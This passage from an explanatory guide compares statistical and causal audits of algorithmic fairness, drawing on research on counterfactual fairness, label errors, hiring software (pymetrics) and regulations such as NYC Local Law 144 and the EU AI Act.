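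Kilbertus and colleagues adapt this approach to models designed to be counterfactually fair. Their main example predicts students' grades at law school from their earlier grades and their admission test scores. They proceed as follows:

1. Assume that the unmeasured influences on grades and test scores are unrelated, and train a model that uses only those influences. If the assumption is right, the model makes the same prediction whatever the student's race.
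2. Now suppose that the unmeasured influences are correlated, for example because a hidden factor such as family support affects both. Choose a strength for the correlation between −1 and 1, and fit the equations again.
3. Use the new equations to calculate how each student's grades and scores would have differed with a different race.
4. Give these counterfactual students to the original model and measure how much its predictions change. The average squared change is the model's unfairness.
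5. Repeat with other strengths.

With more than two features, the software cannot try every combination of correlations, so it searches for the one that makes the model most unfair while keeping each correlation below a limit the auditor chooses.

On the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, then increased gradually until the correlation reached about 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. They suspect that small errors in the equations caused the early jump, so the exact curves may not be reliable.

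They also report that their model remained fairer than two ordinary models at every strength, but this comparison is weak. They measured their own model's unfairness by how much its predictions changed when race changed. For the ordinary models, they measured how far the predictions differed from those of their own model. An ordinary model could therefore look unfair only because it was more accurate. An auditor comparing models should put them all through the same counterfactual test.

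### How many errors in the data would change the result?

The auditor can apply the same approach to wrong labels and to people missing from the data. Fawkes and colleagues developed a tool that needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction. The auditor draws a causal graph of how the fault arises and sets a limit, such as at most 5% wrong labels. The tool then finds the lowest and highest values a fairness measure could take within that limit.

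A small share of wrong labels can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose the records show that 100 people in a group of 1,000 have defaulted, and a model flags 80 of them as risky. It appears to catch 80% of defaulters. But if 5% of the group's labels are wrong, and all 50 errors are unrecorded defaults by people the model didn't flag, the true figure is 80 out of 150, or 53%. If the other group's records are accurate and the model catches 80% of its defaulters, the two groups' rates appear equal when they are actually 53% and 80%.

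Fawkes and colleagues trained three types of model on 14 data sets to satisfy various fairness measures, then calculated how unfair the models could be if the data contained faults. Even small faults could make the original result meaningless. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, partly because it does not use the recorded outcome. Equalized odds was more fragile, and the most fragile were those that compare how often a model's predictions turn out to be right in each group. On the Adult data set, a model trained for equalized odds could reach the maximum possible unfairness on that measure with no more than 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing.

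These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to fall in the most damaging places. Being robust also doesn't make demographic parity the right measure of fairness. But an auditor who reports equal error rates should be able to explain why her labels are accurate enough to support that finding.

Extra assumptions can narrow the range, but they may be wrong. Fawkes and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, where some people reoffend without the police catching them. They assumed that everyone with a recorded offence had really reoffended, and that the police caught a random selection of reoffenders within each racial group. The reoffenders in the records then represent all reoffenders in that group, so the auditor can calculate exactly how many of them the model labels low-risk. The second assumption is doubtful because the police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others. Fawkes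 and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding them one at a time, which shows how much of the result depends on each.

### Testing what the graph implies

The data can sometimes show that a graph is wrong. The supermarket graph has no arrow from religion or home region to experience, and no other influence links them, so it implies that applicants of every religion have the same experience on average. If minority applicants average 4 years and majority applicants average 6, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the graph is missing an arrow or a common cause. The auditor should list and test each independence that her graph implies.

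A graph can pass every independence test and still be wrong, because every other graph in its equivalence class passes the same tests. The standard fairness model, with all its arrows in place, implies no independences, so these tests can't check its assumptions about hidden common causes.

Different influences can also cancel out. In an example adapted from Bhadane and colleagues, a university tosses a coin for each applicant. The sciences admit men on heads and women on tails, and the arts do the reverse. Each department admits half the men and half the women, so sex and admission look unrelated. Yet every applicant would have had the opposite result if they had been the other sex.

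When hidden common causes are possible, a graph may imply no independences but still set limits on the data. Bhadane and colleagues use such limits to test Kruskal's objection. They allow a hidden common cause of department choice and admission, and ask whether the Berkeley records could have arisen without any direct influence of sex. For each department, the test adds two shares:

- the share of men who applied there and got in, or the share of women who did, whichever is larger
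- the share of men who applied there and were rejected, or the share of women who were, whichever is larger

If the sum is above 100% for any department, sex must have influenced admission directly, provided the other assumptions hold. Suppose 90% of men and 90% of women apply to one department, which admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants. Then 72% of all men applied there and were admitted, and 72% of all women applied and were rejected. The sum is 144%, which a hidden cause of both department choice and admission could not explain on its own.

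At Berkeley, the largest sum is only 32%, in Department C. Bhadane and colleagues also allowed for chance by drawing a million sets of admission and rejection rates consistent with the records, and none exceeded the limit. They conclude that no one can tell from the records whether the university was fair.

However, the test could not have found discrimination in this case. The applicants were spread over six departments, none of which attracted more than a third of either sex. Even if every department had admitted all the men and rejected all the women, the largest sum would have been 44%. An auditor should therefore check whether a test could have detected serious discrimination before treating a pass as reassuring.

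### What an audit report should state

A reader needs enough information to see which assumptions the verdict depends on. The auditor should report:

- the graph, with a reason for each missing arrow and for ruling out hidden common causes, and the names or roles of the people who supplied those reasons
- the independences that she tested, the results, and how large a violation the tests could have detected
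- the main figures for each plausible graph, including any graph that reverses the verdict
- the range of possible effects if she allows for hidden causes
- the weakest hidden cause that would change the verdict, compared with a recorded variable
- the share of wrong labels or missing people that would change it
- the records or experiments that could settle the remaining questions

For the loan example, she might write: "The bank approves majority applicants 5 percentage points more often than minority applicants of the same age and job status. We found no recorded reason for this gap. An unrecorded factor could explain the gap if it raised the chance of approval by 25 points and were 20 points more common among the majority. Savings might be such a factor, so the bank should provide data on them."

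## Choosing between a statistical audit and a causal audit

The choice between a statistical audit and a causal audit depends mostly on what someone will do with the result. A statistical audit is quick and hard to dispute, but the difference it measures can have many causes. A causal audit takes more work, and a single wrong arrow in the graph can change its result.

### What each kind of audit needs

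| | Statistical audit | Causal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | each person's group and decision, plus the true outcome for error rates | the same, plus each person's confounders and mediators |
| Expertise | basic statistics | statistics, and people who know how the decisions came about |
| Access to the model | its decisions are enough | its decisions are enough, but running it on altered inputs helps |
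| What it establishes | the size of a difference | how much of the difference each path carries, if the graph is right |
| Who can check it | anyone who has the counts | someone who has the individual records and can judge the graph |

The main advantage of a statistical audit is that it makes few assumptions. If a bank approves 37.6% of minority applicants and 53.4% of majority applicants, anyone can check the gap by counting the applicants and approvals in each group, without first agreeing on what ethnicity is or whether age is a confounder.

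The statistical audit is also easy to repeat. A bank can recalculate the gap every month, and if it jumps from 16 points to 25 after a software update, the bank knows something has changed, even if it doesn't yet know why. Rules with fixed thresholds need a number like this, because a company and a regulator can calculate it separately and get the same result.

The audit still needs enough people. Suppose an employer recommends 18 of 30 white applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants. The Black applicants' rate is 72% of the white applicants' rate, which fails the four-fifths rule, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 60% and 58% would pass the rule even though the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. An auditor should therefore report both the size of a difference and its uncertainty.

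Ferrara proposes tests that adapt to the size of each group and identify groups too small for the audit to detect a given disparity. Another of his methods, CONDOR, tests whether a ranking still depends on the protected attribute after the auditor accounts for relevant features. It doesn't need access to the model's scoring formula. But someone has to decide which features are relevant, and a causal graph makes that decision easier to defend.

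### Why an accurate model can have unequal error rates

Many statistical audits compare a model's error rates between groups and treat a difference as a sign of unfairness. Pfohl and colleagues show that this can be a mistake even if the data are accurate and represent everyone. They assume the goal is to predict the outcome as well as possible in every group, and ask which measures would be equal across groups for the best possible model.

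The choice of audit depends on how the groups differ. In a *covariate shift*, the groups have different features, but people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome. Suppose that in every group, 80% of loan applicants with savings would repay, and 40% of those without savings would. The bank approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, so it approves only the applicants with savings.

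| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with savings (all approved) | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, would repay | 480 | 240 |
| Applicants without savings (all rejected) | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, would repay | 160 | 280 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reliable applicants whom the bank approves | 75% | 46% |
| Share of future defaulters whom the bank approves | 33% | 13% |

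The model violates equalized odds by a wide margin, but it already uses the bank's information as well as possible. Adding more records or a column for group membership would not improve it. The model is calibrated, because approved applicants repay equally often in both groups.

In a *label shift*, the outcome is more common in one group but affects features in the same way in both groups. Suppose a disease affects 400 of 1,000 people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B. A test is positive for 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in each group. A model that flags everyone with a positive test has the same error rates in both groups, but 84% of the people it flags in group A are sick, compared with 47% in group B.

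If the model also receives each patient's group as an input, it can predict these two risks correctly, which restores calibration. With a cut-off of 50%, however, it would no longer flag anyone in group B, so it would miss all the sick people there while still finding 80% of those in group A.

The groups can also differ through an *outcome shift*, where people with the same features have different chances of the outcome, or a *presentation shift*, where the same disease looks different in each group. The table shows which measures the graph guarantees will match across groups if the model is the best possible one.

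| How the groups differ | Best model without the group column | Best model with the group column |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | calibration | calibration |
| Label shift | error rates | calibration |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | neither | calibration |

An auditor can use this table to decide what a difference between groups means. Under covariate shift, poor calibration in one group points to a fault in the model, but unequal error rates do not. Under label shift, even a bad model should have equal error rates if it ignores group. If the error rates clearly differ, the auditor should suspect an error in her graph before a fault in the model.

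These graphs assume less than those in the earlier sections. Pfohl and colleagues represent the differences between groups with hidden factors that vary by group, and don't treat group membership itself as a cause. This avoids the dispute over whether race is a cause, but their method can't show how much of a gap race produced.

Results on seven kinds of artificial data, each with 50,000 training records and 20,000 test records, generally matched the theory. Adding the group column improved predictions except under covariate shift or when the other features already revealed almost everyone's group.

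### Combining the two with weights

Pfohl and colleagues also propose a check that combines both kinds of audit. The auditor uses a graph to choose a variable that could explain a difference in performance, then reweights the records so that this variable has the same distribution on both sides of the comparison.

In the loan example, she could give each group A applicant with savings a weight of 0.5 and each one without savings a weight of 1.75. Group A then has 300 applicants with savings and 700 without, like group B. The bank approves 240 of the 520 reliable applicants in the weighted group, or 46%, the same rate as in group B, so savings explain the whole difference.

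If half of the group B applicants without savings would repay, instead of 40%, the bank would approve only 240 of 590 reliable applicants in group B, or 40.7%, compared with 46.2% in the weighted group A. The remaining gap of 5.5 points would show that applicants without savings are more likely to repay in group B than in group A, and that the bank underestimates them.

Pfohl and colleagues mainly weight the whole population to match one group, rather than weighting one group to match another. This avoids extreme weights when the groups have little in common. But the auditor then partly compares the group with itself, which makes differences look smaller. In the example, she would find a difference of 1.8 points instead of 5.5.

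They tried the method on Californian census records from 2013 to 2018. One task was to predict which of 950,197 people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the records, 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people did. The other task was to predict which of 729,432 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The share who had it ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people.

For the income model, features such as age, education and occupation explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race improved predictions only slightly. For the insurance model, the features generally did not explain the differences, and adding race improved predictions for nearly every group. An auditor of the insurance model would therefore have good reason to look for missing variables, or for columns that mean different things in different groups. She would not need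 to know the true graph to reach this conclusion, because the test can rule out a covariate shift without it.

A bad model can pass the test. In the original loan example, a bank that approved only the applicants *without* savings would also pass, because its mistakes would depend on savings in the same way in both groups. The difference between the groups may also be unfair even if the model passes, since past discrimination may have affected who has savings.

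### When the records leave people out

If the records leave people out, both the comparison between groups and the tests of independence can be misleading. For example, one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations includes 80% of the people without the outcome, but only half of those with the outcome in one group and a quarter of those with it in the other.

In this example, 1,000 people from each group all have a 50% risk of the outcome. The first group's records contain 250 people with the outcome and 400 without it, so the risk appears to be 38%. The second group's records contain 125 people with the outcome and 400 without it, so the risk appears to be 24%. A model that uses group membership as an input will learn these two figures.

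Both predictions match the records, so the auditor finds that the model is well calibrated in each group and that group membership adds no predictive information once the model's score is known. The model underestimates everyone's risk, and the second group's more, but neither result reveals this. A different test, which checks whether people with the same features have the same risk in both groups, would wrongly report a difference.

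The damage depends on what influences selection. If selection depended only on the outcome, the best model that uses group would still give wrong risks, but people with the same score would have the same true risk in each group. To tell whether group also influences selection, the auditor needs to know how the records came about, so even a purely statistical audit rests on some causal assumptions.

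### Hiring tools that pass on average

A statistical audit can also go wrong because the auditor compares groups at the wrong level. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants for employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 50%.

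The records cover 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the software passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had already reached the same conclusion.

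Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as disadvantaging a group if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Share of these that disadvantaged the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
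| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Further applications recommended if the group had matched the highest rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The third row gives shares of applications, although Dunham (2026) reports them as shares of applicants in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. The true figures for applicants are slightly higher.

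In these records, large gaps within some positions disappeared when all positions were combined, which is almost the reverse of Berkeley, where a large overall gap mostly disappeared within departments. Bommasani and colleagues found these gaps without a causal graph by making the comparison separately for each job, as American guidelines on hiring already require. Their audit is statistical, and it may understate the problem because most applicants did not report their race.

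A statistical audit also can't show why the gaps arose. The models used only data from the games, so race could not influence a recommendation directly. A causal audit would examine which games produced the gaps, whether doing well in them makes someone better at the job, and how the choice of current employees affected what the models learned. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models worked, so they could not say whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

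The study also found that, of the people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% every time, which is more than independent decisions would produce. By contrast, other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and got results consistent with independent decisions. The people rejected every time need not share a race or sex, so comparing groups would not reveal the problem, and either kind of audit could miss it.

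Access to the software allowed a more direct test. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 495 of its models on 939 of the applicants, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. These results show the counterfactual of whether the software would have recommended each applicant for other jobs. Finding this out requires no equations for people's lives, because the software always gives the same answer for the same game results.

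### How to cheat in each kind of audit

A company can pass a statistical audit by choosing a flattering comparison. Bommasani and colleagues imagine software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but recommends men and women at the same rate overall. A company could also advertise jobs it doesn't intend to fill and recommend every minority applicant for them. If the rules let it choose among several measures, it can report whichever one it passes.

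In a causal audit, a company can cheat by choosing a graph that makes it look fairer. Suppose the loan officers in the earlier example favour the majority by 5 points, and the bank starts recording their impression of each applicant's "reliability". If this rating carries all of their favouritism, adding it to the graph as a mediator reduces the direct effect from 5 points to zero. The bank can then claim that reliability is a business necessity, although its decisions have not changed.

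Anyone who reads the graph can object to that rating, but the public may never see the graph, and outsiders can't recalculate the effects without the individual records. A regulator could reduce the risk by having the company submit its graph before seeing the results and letting an independent auditor test a rival graph on the same records.

A company can pass both kinds of audit even if it has chosen the wrong thing to predict. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that an audit should identify who chose a system's objective and what the alternatives were. In the health-cost example, a causal graph helps only if the auditor thinks to include illness as well as cost.

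### What the rules ask for

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on statistical audits. Akin Gump's *Postponement of NYC Law Regulating Use of AI in Employment Decisions* (2023) explains that employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city set enforcement to begin on 5 July 2023. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the audit examines a tool's possible disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must publish the results but don't have to act on them.

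The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example appears to merge all of this data, which could hide the differences they found between positions. They recommend that auditors calculate the ratios for each position instead.

Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate and that the responsible agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

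The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach, setting requirements in Article 10 for the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). The European Commission's *Article 10* page also lists an examination for possible biases and "the formulation of assumptions" about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

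Article 10 doesn't require a causal graph or name a fairness measure. But a graph would be a good way to record those assumptions. It would show, for example, that a hospital is using cost to stand for illness.

These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

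The same regulation lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must also keep the data from other parties and delete them afterwards. These conditions protect people's privacy, but they make a causal audit harder for outsiders to check, because a company can publish counts much more easily than individual records.

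The European standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists a version dated November 2026. The standard will set measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and models. Its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification", so which biases it covers may depend largely on what they specify.

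An earlier technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), has sections on Simpson's paradox and on measures such as demographic parity and equalized odds. The new standard could arrive faster than usual. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final formal vote if the consultation before it has a positive outcome.

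### Causal arguments in court

No regulator or court appears to have publicly based a decision on a fairness audit that used a formal causal graph. But American courts have long accepted statistical models that compare people with similar qualifications, and the parties often disagree about which qualifications to hold constant, a question that causal audits also raise.

In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, for example, the university's staff had given each applicant a "personal rating" for qualities such as kindness and courage. The experts' models showed a significant disadvantage for Asian American applicants only when the models left out this rating. The plaintiffs' expert argued that race had influenced the rating. In a causal graph, that would make the rating a mediator, and holding it constant would hide part of race's effect on admission. The trial judge considered both versions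 and ruled for Harvard in 2019. The Supreme Court later ruled against Harvard on other grounds.

A graph would have shown the judge what the experts disagreed about and why the disagreement changed the result, though it would not have settled whether race influenced the rating.

### Which audit to use

A statistical audit is the better choice for monitoring a system in use and for checking a legal threshold. It is also better when the auditor has only counts, or when nobody can defend a causal graph. The auditor should compare groups at the level where decisions are made, such as each job or department, and report that she has not established the cause of any difference.

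A causal audit is worth the effort when the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a bank needs to know whether to retrain its loan officers or reconsider how much weight it gives to permanent jobs. It should also consider a causal audit before it trains a model on its past decisions.

If an auditor only suspects that a model reacts to names or pronouns, a name swap is enough.

A hospital that finds unequal error rates should use both a statistical and a causal audit. It can start with Pfohl and colleagues' weighted comparison to see whether differences in age or illness explain the gap. If they don't, it can check a sample of diagnoses and draw a fuller graph of how patients reach the hospital and get tested.

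Both kinds of audit also suit a large lender, which could calculate each group's approval rate every month and carry out a causal audit whenever the gap changes sharply. It should schedule some causal audits even when the gap is small, because opposite effects may be cancelling out.
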